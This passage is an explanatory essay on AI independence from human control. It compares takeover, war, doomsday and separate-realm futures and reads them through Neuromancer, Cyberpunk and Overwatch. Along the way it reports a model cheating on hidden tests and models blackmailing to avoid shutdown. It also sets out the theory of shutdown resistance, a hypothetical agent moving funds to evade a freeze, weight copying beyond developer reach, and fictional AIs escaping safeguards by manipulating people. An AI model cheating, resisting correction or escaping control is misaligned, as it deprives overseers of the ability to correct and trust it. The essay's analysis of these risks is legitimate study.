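# Separate realms for humans and AIs: the Neuromancer future compared with doomsday, war and internet takeover

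## What it means for AI to be independent of humans

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems work for people. Companies, governments and private users give them their tasks, pay for the machines they run on and can switch them off. If AIs stopped answering to people, the result could be human extinction, a war against machines, an internet that people no longer control, or two societies living side by side. Fiction offers versions of all of these, and well-known examples include William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and the games *Cyberpunk* and *Overwatch*. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, traces the popular fear of a disobedient machine to HAL, the ship's computer in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns off the astronauts' life support. "Answering to people" covers several things, and an AI could stop doing one of them but continue doing the others.

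### The basic terms

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developers of the strongest models usually keep the weights on servers they control. Customers send requests to these servers and get answers back, and the developer can close an account at will. But the developer controls only the copies on its own servers. If somebody copied the weights to rented chips in another country, that copy would keep running after the developer shut down the original, as long as a person or an AI paid the rent.

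An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. A chatbot asked about trains to Vienna lists them, while an agent can compare the fares, buy the ticket and book another if the railway cancels the train.

An AI system is aligned if its goals match what its makers intend. Mismatches can appear even in routine work. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model's interim submissions included code that exposed details of a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The testers wanted the model to solve the problems, not just score highly. METR cautions that the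 wording of the prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. Nobody lost control of the model, because alignment is separate from independence. A badly aligned agent can still be switched off, while an agent that nobody could switch off would be independent even if it were well aligned.

### Four parts of independence

AI systems are independent of humans to the degree that they choose their own goals, secure their own resources, deal directly with one another, and cannot be corrected or switched off by people.

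An AI can be independent of humans in some respects and not in others. Consider an agent that trades shares for a small fund and pays for its data and compute out of the profits. It is fairly independent in its resources, but in every other respect it is a tool. The manager sets its goal, which is the best return within a fixed limit on losses. The agent exchanges nothing with other AIs except market orders, and one call to the broker can freeze its account. If the manager instead paid all the bills but let the agent decide what to pursue, the agent would have its own goals but no resources. If it negotiated with other funds' agents in messages that no person reads, while still following orders and depending on an allowance, it would have contact with other AIs but no other form of independence. If it learned that its account was about to be frozen and moved the money to another broker, because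 a frozen account earns nothing, it would be resisting correction to pursue a goal that a human gave it.

Published definitions of AI autonomy differ. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement, which makes autonomy the developer's choice. By this definition, a program that does calculations in the background all day is more autonomous than an agent that can alter files but seeks approval for each change, though the program may affect much less. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to independence in the sense used here. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including self-sufficiency and self-directedness, the latter of which includes generating one's own goals. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection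 and decision support framework* (2025) treats contact among AIs as a property separate from both autonomy and the pursuit of goals. This distinction is important because agents that never communicate remain separate tools with separate owners and cannot form anything like a society, whatever each can do alone.

AI systems are self-sufficient, in the strict sense that matters for the long-run futures, if they can keep their power, chips and machines going without human labour. An AI could be rich and still be far from self-sufficient, because the data centre it rents compute from depends on electricians, and the chips come from factories full of human workers.

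Resistance to correction has attracted the most theory because it seems to follow from few assumptions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) sets out the argument that a system can make progress on almost any objective only while it runs, so staying in operation is useful whatever its final goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has put this into three theorems, which show that agents meeting modest-looking conditions on rational choice will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or in a perverse variant to get it pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. An agent that gives up at the first error is useless for a long project, so people want agents that persist through setbacks, but an agent that treats a stop order as another setback will persist through that too.

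The argument assumes that the system has an ordinary goal and holds it firmly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed systems that remain uncertain about what people want from them. Such systems have much less reason to resist a correction, since the correction may be right. Vincent Conitzer, another computer scientist, has explored a stranger design in which the system's main goal is to be shut down. The system would do useful work while it was too weak to bring about its own shutdown, and would turn itself off if it became strong enough to break its containment.

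People disagree about whether present systems have anything like a drive to survive. Stone reports experiments in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown, and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio sees a sense of self-preservation in such results. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines, suspects that the models may be playing the rogue AIs of the stories in their training data, but she doubts that the difference would matter much to the people affected. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang rejects the larger fear altogether and argues that those who voice it are attributing the scorched-earth habits of startup founders to machines. His argument weakens the case for expecting an AI that craves conquest, but it applies less to the trading agent, which moved the money without craving anything.

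Some elements of independence have already appeared in AI systems, but only separately. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists self-replication, the acquisition of resources beyond an agent's intended scope, and resistance to shutdown as distinct behaviours that researchers have observed in leading models. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. These findings are compatible because a system can show one of these behaviours in a trial without being able to sustain itself.

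### Four futures

Different combinations of the four parts lead to different futures. In separate realms, AIs and humans each run their own affairs in their own domain but still trade, talk or interfere with each other. In an internet takeover, AIs without an owner spread across computer networks and people cannot remove them. In a physical war, AIs and humans fight with weapons, robots and factories. In doomsday, AI quickly gains power that nobody can resist, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its freedom.

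Nobody has observed any of these, so the entries in the table are readings of the definitions.

| | Separate realms | Internet takeover | Physical war | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How fast people lose control** | Probably over years, and only outside their own domain | Over days or months, once copies spread faster than people delete them | In stages, as each side wins and loses ground | Quickly, perhaps before anyone organises a response |
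| **What the AIs hold** | A domain of their own, such as certain networks and data centres | Copies of their weights, and compute on many machines | Weapons, robots and the factories that replace them | Power that no human group can resist |
| **What they still need from people** | Whatever they trade for: electricity, chips, repairs | Almost everything physical, since people run the power stations | Little, or the human side could starve them of supplies | In the end nothing, or only labour that they can compel |
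| **How people find out** | From ordinary dealings, or from an open declaration | Security staff delete copies and the copies return | From the first attacks | Late, possibly too late to act |
| **Life afterwards** | People govern themselves and bargain with a neighbour they do not control | Daily life goes on with networks that nobody can trust | Destruction, then victory, defeat or a truce | No people, or people with no say over their future |

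The futures differ most in the third row. AIs that need human electricians have a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content. That need also lets people threaten to cut the power, although doing so would cut off their own hospitals and banks too if the AIs had spread through the same data centres. Self-sufficient AIs would no longer have that reason to keep people alive and content, or be vulnerable to that threat.

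Actual warnings do not always fit neatly into one category. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, who expects that AI systems that had repeatedly improved themselves could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". A conflict won that easily belongs under doomsday rather than physical war, which requires that people can hold out for a while. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Neither would count as doomsday unless the loss were permanent. Mother Jones treats such short timescales as outliers even among people who worry about extinction, and many of the premises as hotly contested.

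One of these futures can also lead to another. Suppose that AIs without an owner have spread through the internet and every attempt to remove them fails. Banks, hospitals and governments would then have good reason to leave the internet and build new networks that admit only machines they have checked. The AIs left on the old network would still need electricity, and people would still want something from them, at least an end to the break-ins. If the two sides struck a bargain over these needs, the internet takeover would have ended in partition with trade, which is the separate realms future. A war could reach the same point through a truce. Separate realms could also lead to doomsday, because a settlement that rests on the AIs' need for human labour would lose its basis if they became self-sufficient.

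AI independence need not begin with a revolt. Decisions, resources and influence could pass to AI systems little by little, a process called gradual divergence. People could also hand them over on purpose, which the commentator thezvi calls "handoverism" and opposes in *AI #197*.

### What AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI without an owner would have to manage its own affairs for months, so it matters how long a task it can complete unaided. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

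Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for a task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). A time horizon is therefore incomplete without its success rate. If β is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of only four hours.

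In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses more than a hundred software tasks, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set. Higher figures are extrapolations, such as the 30 to 40 hours that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated for the strongest available models from an index Anthropic keeps of its own models.

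Length is only one of the difficulties. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how the testers treated its cheating that no single number could represent it. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks, with ten working days of access, and did not try to assess its alignment. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and more tasks that require judgment. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. But when the testers asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse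 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from actual workplaces are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty or ambiguous tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that follow METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist may work up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves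 a gap of three or four times. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall at the research institute Epoch AI, where none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard set for employees.

These tests measure how well AIs do jobs that people chose, on compute that people supplied, in runs that people could stop. An AI on its own would also have to earn money, rent chips and recover from its own mistakes with nobody to restart it. At OpenAI, agents still fail at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a researcher an afternoon or a whole day. An AI without an owner would need either a far higher success rate or enough copies of itself to keep going despite the failures.

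## Neuromancer, Cyberpunk and Overwatch

Novelists and game designers can make an AI as competent as the plot requires, so their stories are no evidence of what real systems can do. The stories are more useful as thought experiments, because a writer who sets AIs free has to decide what they want, who restrains them, how they escape and how they live with people afterwards. Readers can then examine the assumptions behind those choices. In *Neuromancer*, the *Cyberpunk* games and *Overwatch*, companies build powerful AIs and somebody loses control of them. The AIs in *Neuromancer* then mostly ignore humanity, while those in *Cyberpunk* end up behind a wall. In *Overwatch*, they fight a world war and afterwards have to live among the people they fought.

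### Neuromancer and its sequels

*Neuromancer* (1984) follows Case, a hacker who stole from his employers. They punished him by damaging his nervous system so that he can no longer enter the matrix, a worldwide computer network that hackers connect to through their brains and see as a landscape of light. Armitage, a former officer, pays for a cure and hires Case for a burglary with Molly, a mercenary with blades under her fingernails. Case and Molly investigate Armitage and find that he works for an AI called Wintermute. Apple TV will release a ten-part adaptation from 22 January 2027.

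Wintermute belongs to Tessier-Ashpool, a family company whose members spend most of their time in frozen sleep in a villa on an orbital resort. The AI has a limited form of Swiss citizenship, but the company owns its original software and the computer it runs on. The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind that helps Case, thinks it is ridiculous to grant citizenship to an AI's thoughts when somebody else owns its brain. An authority called the Turing Registry polices all AIs. The Flatline explains that "every AI ever built has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead," meaning that the Registry will wipe any AI that begins to make itself smarter.

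Wintermute wants to merge with a second AI, the Neuromancer of the title. Marie-France Tessier, who founded the family with her husband, imagined AIs that would make the company's decisions. The two AIs are halves of one mind. Wintermute plans and acts on the world, while Neuromancer has a stable personality and can keep copies of dead people running. Case concludes that Marie-France must have built the urge to merge into Wintermute, which cannot say what it will become afterwards. The AI's rebellion therefore carries out one human's plan by breaking rules that other humans made. Neuromancer has no such urge, resists the merger and tries to keep Case forever on a simulated beach with a copy of his murdered girlfriend.

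Wintermute cannot free itself. Its release requires two actions at the same moment. Someone must use a Chinese military virus, the only thing that can cut through the ice, the defensive programs protecting Neuromancer in the matrix. Someone must also speak a password to a terminal inside the family's villa. Wintermute's hardware prevents it from knowing the password, even if a person told it. The safeguard fails when Wintermute finds people to do both.

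Wintermute finds its human helpers by methods that any human schemer could use. It finds Corto, a colonel who lost his mind after a botched military raid, and builds the personality of Armitage in his damaged mind. It has surgeons repair Case, then tells him through Armitage that sacs of poison are dissolving in his blood and that he will get the antidote after the job. It impersonates people he knows. It sounds like prophecy to the elders of a Rastafarian colony in orbit. Hardly anyone in the crew helps out of sympathy for machines, and most would have done the same for a human employer with the same money and threats. When agents of the Turing Registry arrest Case, one of them reminds him that "for thousands of years men dreamed of pacts with demons." He has no good answer, and Wintermute kills the agents with the resort's machines.

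The legal controls fail at their weakest point, a labour market where anyone can hire a criminal anonymously. This part of the plot relies least on invented technology, because an AI with money, a telephone and a convincing voice could recruit people who never learned what they were working for.

The merger succeeds, and the new mind spreads through the entire matrix. Some time later it appears on a screen in Case's hotel room. Case asks whether it is running the world now, or is God. "Things aren't different," it answers. "Things are things." It spends its time talking to its own kind. It has already found one in the Alpha Centauri system, through radio transmissions that people recorded in the 1970s but didn't understand. Case gets his money, buys a new liver and goes back to work.

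This is the purest form of the separate realms future, and it depends on a large assumption about motive. Until the merger, Wintermute treats people as tools. It kills Armitage when his mind gives way, and it would have let Case's poison run its course. Nothing in the plot makes the merged mind kinder. It leaves humanity alone because it already has what it wanted and has found company it prefers. This kind of ending is possible when an AI's goal can be completed. If Marie-France had given Wintermute a goal that is never complete, such as making the family as rich as possible, the merged mind would have had a reason to keep interfering, and far more power to do it. Gibson also leaves the Turing Registry out of the ending. This police force existed to prevent such an event and has presumably noticed it, but Case never hears what they tried.

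*Count Zero* (1986) takes place seven years later, when the realms are less separate. The single mind has broken up into many. These fragments present themselves to hackers in the matrix as the loa, the spirits of Haitian Vodou, because they found these roles the best suited to dealing with humans. A group of believers in a New Jersey housing project treats them as loa. Beauvoir, one of the believers, explains that Vodou is mainly about getting things done and has little to do with salvation. People and loa trade favours, and both sides mostly keep their word.

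The loa also act without asking. They gave the scientist Christopher Mitchell the knowledge behind a new kind of biological computer chip, and in exchange he implanted the technology in the brain of his young daughter Angie without her knowledge or consent. She can now enter the matrix without a machine, and the loa can speak through her. When the billionaire Josef Virek goes after the same technology to make himself immortal, they lure him into the open with a series of mysterious artworks, and one of the loa kills him through the mind of a teenage hacker. Virek is unsympathetic, but his death shows how lopsided the arrangement is, since the AIs can intervene in human lives whenever they have a reason and most people do not know that they exist.

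*Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), set another eight years later, describes the break-up. The matrix became aware of itself and, at the same moment, of another mind near Alpha Centauri. It then broke apart, and the fragments took on the shapes of the loa. At the end of the novel, Angie and the hacker leave their bodies, move permanently into the Aleph, a dense block of hardware that contains a small world, and prepare to visit the other mind. By this point the realms have begun to mix, since people now live in the AIs' domain.

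The break-up makes it harder to bargain with free AIs. Case could have talked to one mind that spoke for the whole matrix. Seven years later, nobody can speak for all the fragments or make them keep a promise, so people can only deal with each one separately.

### Cyberpunk and the Blackwall

Mike Pondsmith designed *Cyberpunk*, a tabletop role-playing game, in 1988. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk [game]* describes its early editions and *Neuromancer* as products of the same culture. The latest edition, *Cyberpunk RED*, takes place in 2045, according to *The Roleplaying Game of the Dark Future* by the publisher, R. Talsorian Games. The video game *Cyberpunk 2077* (2020) continues the game's history from there.

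Some AIs in this world had no owner even before the disaster that shapes it. They lived in relay stations and minor processors of the Net, the games' version of the internet, where somebody could discover them at any time. The Cyberpunk Wiki, which players compile from the games and rulebooks, describes how they found room. Some bartered with other AIs to sublet processor space. Some moved into a computer that had no AI and kept doing its work so that nobody noticed them. Others invaded another AI's machine and killed that AI. An AI that faced destruction could also "spore" by compressing its highest functions into a small file, attaching a simple search program, and sending copies through the Net to look for somewhere to unpack.

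Gibson's AIs never have to pay for the computers they run on. In *Cyberpunk*, computing power is scarce, and the scarcity leads to rent, fraud and murder among the AIs even when no humans are involved. The designers evidently thought about what an AI without an owner would need from day to day, and concluded that it would have to rent computing power.

The disaster, called the DataKrash, occurs in the early 2020s of the games' history, when the hacker Rache Bartmoss releases a set of viruses called R.A.B.I.D.S. They break open the big corporations' data stores and ruin the Net for ordinary use. The results include a collapse of the stock exchange and a halt to international trade, according to the game's World Compendium, as quoted by Sportskeeda. The viruses also free a number of military AIs and make them more dangerous. As in *Neuromancer*, a human frees the AIs, but Bartmoss does so unintentionally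 while trying to hurt corporations.

Mateusz Tomaszkiewicz, the quest director of *Cyberpunk 2077*, told TheGamer that people could not switch off what was left because there were too many servers across the world. People retreated instead to a new network that was safer, slower and much smaller. NetWatch, which polices the Net, separated it from the old one with a barrier called the Blackwall. The Blackwall is itself an AI, and its only purpose is to keep the other AIs out. According to a rumour in the game, which nobody on the human side can check, the AIs on the far side helped to build it or at least allowed it.

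This is an internet takeover that became a lasting partition. It differs from separate realms because the two sides have no settlement. The AIs constantly probe the wall for weak points. NetWatch tries to prevent all contact and, officially, nobody crosses. Humanity has permanently lost the larger network, along with most of what was stored there.

People inside the wall threaten it as well as attackers outside. It holds only if every group leaves it alone, and many groups in the games stand to gain by opening it a little, while everyone shares the risk. The Voodoo Boys, a gang of expert hackers, want to contact the free AIs. Wallace (2020) writes in *Cyberspace Is One Of Cyberpunk 2077's Greatest Mysteries* that they want power over the Net and an advantage over NetWatch, while TheGamer writes that they hope the AIs can help humanity progress. They may well have both motives. Another gang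 and a corporation secretly tamper with rogue AIs. The expansion *Phantom Liberty* centers on Songbird, a government hacker whose implants put her in touch with the Blackwall, as GamesRadar+ describes in *Phantom Liberty players think they've found a tease for Cyberpunk 2077's sequel*. Her president has been using her as a weapon by having her reach through it.

Alt Cunningham's story gives the fullest picture of life on the other side. She was a programmer whose work on moving minds into computers became Soulkiller, a program that extracts a person's mind from the body and imprisons it. The Arasaka corporation kidnapped her and used it on her. What was left of her in digital form escaped into the Net. After a plague emptied Hong Kong, she set up a refuge in the ruined city's computers, first for Soulkiller's other victims and then for AIs of every sort. The refuge is the closest thing in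 the games to a city of machines. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, her former lover Johnny Silverhand claims that she built it for Kang Tao, an arms corporation.

By 2077 Cunningham is closer to a rogue AI than to the woman she was. The player's character, V, is dying when they meet. V carries a chip with a copy of Silverhand's mind, which is overwriting V's own. Cunningham does not regard this as her problem, but she changes her mind when V and Silverhand offer her access to Mikoshi, Arasaka's vault of captured minds. Once V gets her inside, Cunningham kills the employees around the vault, separates V from Silverhand as agreed, and forces the imprisoned minds to merge with her. Most routes through the game end with some version of this mission, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk 2077*.

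This trade between realms covers only what each side needs. Cunningham needs a body to carry her into the building, and V needs a mind that can operate Soulkiller. The captives in Mikoshi have no say in it. Some of the minds Cunningham rescues might prefer to remain separate, but she makes them part of herself without asking. A peaceful deal between an AI and one human can still be terrible for third parties.

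Cunningham also warns V that the AIs beyond the wall badly want a physical "platform", a way to act on the material world. The technology is still too crude to give them one on a large scale, but she adds that "this will not last." Stories already circulate of people with glowing blue eyes who serve as bodies for AIs and quietly steer politics and finance. The Blackwall may therefore protect people less than the shortage of good robots does, and human engineers are working to end that shortage for their own purposes.

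Unlike the AIs behind the wall, Delamain is well behaved, rich and correctable. He runs a taxi company in Night City and has raised both its profits and the quality of its service. He owns, in effect, a fleet, a garage and a brand, and customers like him. When several of his cabs develop personalities of their own, he asks V, the player character, to bring them back. In his control room, V can eventually restore him to his original state, destroy his core or merge him with the runaways. Delamain has more resources than most humans in the game, but one person with a tool can still take everything from him.

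The games' story requires the Old Net to keep working for about half a century after its users have left. Tomaszkiewicz explains why nobody has found every server, but not how the servers still have power and working parts in 2077, in cities emptied by war and plague.

### Overwatch and the Omnic Crisis

*Overwatch* (2016) is a team shooting game, and its maker, Blizzard, tells most of the story outside it, in comics, short films and character biographies. Some decades from now, the Omnica Corporation sells omnics, robots for housework and industry. Factories with human staff cannot keep up with demand, so the company builds omniums, huge automated plants that make robots day and night. According to the Overwatch Wiki, it replaces the human workers because they cause delays and need sleep. Sweden cancels an omnium under construction in Stockholm, where residents have protested, but other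 countries go ahead with theirs.

The most capable AIs in this world are the god programs, which run most of its infrastructure. In the Overwatch Wiki's transcript of the animated series *Genesis* (2023), a robotics engineer remembers this as an extraordinary time when anything was possible, when AIs managed the food supply to prevent famine and saved people from their own mistakes. People had gladly handed over a great deal of control before any machine attacked, because the arrangement worked.

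Omnica then collapses when investigators uncover fraud. The omniums close, but the omnics already sold stay in service. A god program called Anubis takes over the production lines in the poorly guarded plants, designs its own war machines and seizes control of omnics around the world. The resulting war, the Omnic Crisis, reaches every continent, and Anubis counters every strategy that people try. Forces from the Detroit omnium besiege Toronto.

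Anubis is strong because its troops have to obey it, and it loses after they become able to refuse. Aurora, the first omnic with a mind of her own, sacrifices herself to give sentience to every other omnic on Earth. According to the Overwatch Wiki, some stay loyal to Anubis, but others lay down their weapons or change sides. Overwatch, an international strike team of soldiers and scientists, destroys the command system in a series of raids and finally storms Anubis's base in Cairo. The war ends some months later.

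The machines in *Overwatch* act together only because they are controlled remotely, whereas many stories of robot war give "the machines" a single will of their own. Once free, they disagree with each other about humans as much as humans disagree about them. The plot has to assume that one mind can send sentience to millions of others in a moment, and that sentience brings recognisably human moral judgement with it. Nobody knows of anything like that. If the omnics had instead woken up with no interest in human lives, humans would have lost the war.

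The victors quarantine Anubis instead of destroying it. In the comic *Mission Statement*, which the forum post *God Programs* quotes, Anubis breaks out of a facility run by a private security firm, and one of the firm's officers reflects that her company should have upgraded the facility years ago.

After the war, people have to decide what to do with millions of surviving omnics, former weapons that are now persons. Blizzard Watch's *Overwatch Robots with Soul* (2016) recounts that the omnics' future is uncertain at first and that the loss of so much robot labour shakes the world economy. Legal recognition has a precedent. According to *Overwatch 2*, a recap of the second episode of *Genesis*, a court declared the omnic Aurora a sentient being before the war. That ruling does not settle the rights of other omnics, whose treatment depends on where they live.

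The African city of Numbani was founded after the war as a place where humans and omnics could live in peace. Blizzard's description, reproduced in the Overwatch Wiki's *Numbani*, presents it as one of the few places where they are equals. It has also become one of the most technically advanced cities in the world. Conditions for omnics are much worse in London. Omnics built much of the modern city, yet most of those there lack basic rights and live in a crowded underground district. PC Gamer points out that the attacking team on the London map is trying to wipe them out.

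Australia deliberately tries to create separate realms. The forum post *JunkerTown lore* collects what Blizzard has published about it. As part of a peace deal, the government gives the country's omnium and the land around it to the surviving omnics as a permanent home, which drives out the people already living there. They form a militia, attack the omnium and overload its fusion core. The explosion destroys the plant and turns the outback into a radioactive wasteland, where the human survivors then have to live.

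This plot is perhaps the most politically realistic of those discussed here. Both governments and omnics want the deal, and the land can support it, but it still fails because the people who lose by it were not a party to it. A separate realm with factories needs a site, and people generally live near it, whereas a realm on a computer network might displace nobody.

The omnics disagree over how to respond. The Shambali are an order of robot monks in the Himalayas who came to believe, after long meditation, that omnics have souls as humans do. Their leader, Mondatta, preaches harmony between the two until an assassin shoots him in London. Null Sector has given up on persuasion. It seizes part of London during an earlier uprising and later attacks cities around the world. Its founder, Ramattra, began as a war machine that Anubis built to lead its troops. He later joined the monks, but left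 when peaceful teaching failed to stop the killing of omnics. In the story missions of 2023, his liberation movement does what Anubis did and forces other omnics to fight, using devices that override their will.

Even open war does not stop all dealings between humans and omnics. In Russia the omnium becomes active again long after the Crisis, and the company Volskaya Industries builds giant fighting machines to hold it off. The short film *Infiltration* (2016) reveals that the head of the company has been getting her technology from the omnics that Russia is fighting. She needs it to win the war, and someone on the omnic side apparently benefits from supplying it.

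### AIs that leave, govern or exterminate

Other well-known stories settle the same matters more simply. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), people buy an operating system with a personality, and many of them fall in love with it. Samantha, who belongs to a lonely letter-writer called Theodore, eventually tells him that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave together for somewhere humans cannot follow. They part on affectionate terms and take nothing with them, because they have written an upgrade that lets them think without matter. An AI that still needed chips could leave only by taking someone's data centre.

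In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, the AIs, called Minds, stay among humans and take charge. They run the ships and artificial worlds on which trillions of people live, and make most of the important decisions. Citizens have everything they need and can do nearly anything they like. Even a murderer faces only social disgrace and a drone that follows him to stop him killing again. The Minds don't need people, but look after them because they enjoy it or because they were made with values that lead them to. It is debatable whether the citizens are free, because they can leave the Culture, and some do, but those who stay could not overrule a Mind that stopped being kind.

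In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a defence computer, decides to exterminate humanity almost as soon as it becomes aware of itself, and starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds a motive, which is that Skynet's operators panicked and tried to switch it off. Automated factories build its hunting machines, but it still uses human labour for a while. Kyle Reese, a soldier from that future, has a number burned into his arm from a camp where the machines kept some prisoners alive to load corpses for disposal. The war lasts for decades and humans win it, so by the definitions used earlier Skynet belongs under physical war rather than doomsday.

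The AIs in *Her*, the Culture novels and *The Terminator* differ more in what they want from people than in how powerful they are. Samantha no longer wants anything from them, the Minds want their company, and Skynet wants to stop them from shutting it down. Each motive is simple and stays the same throughout the story. Gibson, Pondsmith and Blizzard let their AIs disagree, split up and change their minds, which makes the futures they imagine harder to classify.

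### Scoring the three worlds

The scores in the table run from 0 (none) to 3 (full independence in that respect) and are judgements based on the plots. Anubis and the free omnics have separate columns because an average would not describe either accurately.

| | *Neuromancer*: the merged AI | *Cyberpunk*: rogue AIs beyond the Blackwall | *Overwatch*: Anubis during the war | *Overwatch*: omnics after the war |
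|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chooses its own goals** | 3. The urge to merge came from a designer, but nobody set what followed | 3. Their aims range from curiosity to escape | 3. It pursues a war that no human ordered | 3. Some become monks, others militants |
| **Secures its own resources** | 2. It has money and the run of the matrix, on other people's machines | 2. They hold abandoned servers but have almost no bodies | 3. It has factories, raw materials and an army | 1. Most depend on human economies, and the omnium they received is gone |
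| **Deals with other AIs** | 3. It looks for its own kind as far as Alpha Centauri | 3. They barter, fight and share a refuge | 1. It mostly gives orders | 3. They have their own faith, politics and quarrels |
| **Escapes correction and shutdown** | 3. The Turing Registry no longer matters | 2. Nobody can delete them, but the wall confines them | 1. People defeat and quarantine it, though it later breaks out | 1. Humans can kill them, and other machines can override them |

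A high score does not determine the outcome. The merged AI and the rogue AIs have nearly the same scores, but the merged AI leaves people in peace while the rogue AIs test the wall every day. Anubis commands more material resources than anyone else in the table but loses because its army depends on a single chain of command that an enemy can cut.

None of the three worlds explains how the machines are maintained. The matrix runs on hardware that needs power, cooling and spare parts. *Neuromancer* has a possible answer that Gibson does not spell out, which is that corporations and governments go on maintaining their own computers and unknowingly pay for the mind that runs on them. This would work for as long as nobody noticed or minded the cost. But the mind would depend on the human economy, and it could ignore human affairs only until a war or a long depression shut down the data centres.

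That answer doesn't work for *Cyberpunk*, because people have abandoned the Old Net. Somebody must have been replacing failed drives in the ruins of Hong Kong, and the AIs have no hands. Either humans do the work for pay, in which case far more gets through the wall than NetWatch admits, or the AIs have had robots all along and don't need the platform they are said to want.

*Overwatch* comes closest to filling the gap, because it has factories, called omniums, that make robots. Omnica promised that the omniums would sustain themselves, but they slowly began to break down, according to an early Blizzard Watch summary of the story. During the war Anubis built at least one more, which the Overwatch Wiki describes as "built by machines for machines", without the safety features that human workers would need. Blizzard does not explain who mined the metal for it or made the chips. After the war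 the omniums stop producing omnics, so each death reduces their number. Ramattra fears that omnics will go extinct, and this fear drives him from the monastery to Null Sector as much as his anger at humans does.

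## Separate human and AI realms outside fiction

Writers who forecast separate realms have to explain more than novelists do. Since the 1990s they have proposed that distance, speed, property, unpredictability or market rules might keep humans and AIs apart. Most of these proposals concern a distant future. Only the one about markets, from researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, concerns systems that companies are already building.

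### Machines that move into space

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, describes intelligent machines as the children of our minds and expects us to want them to surpass us. The Futurist (1999) summarises the book's future for humans as a long retirement that could begin by 2050, with robots doing all the work. People may end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

Moravec imagines humans and machines separated by distance. In his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he argues that human bodies suit Earth and little else, so space will belong to machines. In Moravec's later book, according to an online review by the reader barry_sweezey, the machines expand into space, use the universe's matter and energy for their own ends, and perhaps leave Earth to people.

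Moravec thought the split could begin by accident, without a robot rebellion. In a 1995 interview, excerpted in an Elon University archive, he explained that a company would need to send only a small "seed colony" of robots to start work in space. If the company then went out of business and left its research division there unsupervised, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife."

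Robot companies send money back to Earth as long as they have owners and premises there. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec suggests that any robot company settling in a country should pay taxes to the local population, which could then live on that money as Kuwait lives on its oil. He wants international rules to protect countries too weak to bargain. The scheme covers only companies that a government can reach, so it would not cover the abandoned division.

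The arrangement is also temporary. Platt (1995) reports in *Superhumanism*, the magazine profile that contains the interview, that Moravec expected the robots to eventually absorb Earth and considered this both desirable and inevitable. His predicted dates deserve less trust than the mechanism he described, since he also expected universal robots capable of complex work by 2010.

### Minds that run too fast for people

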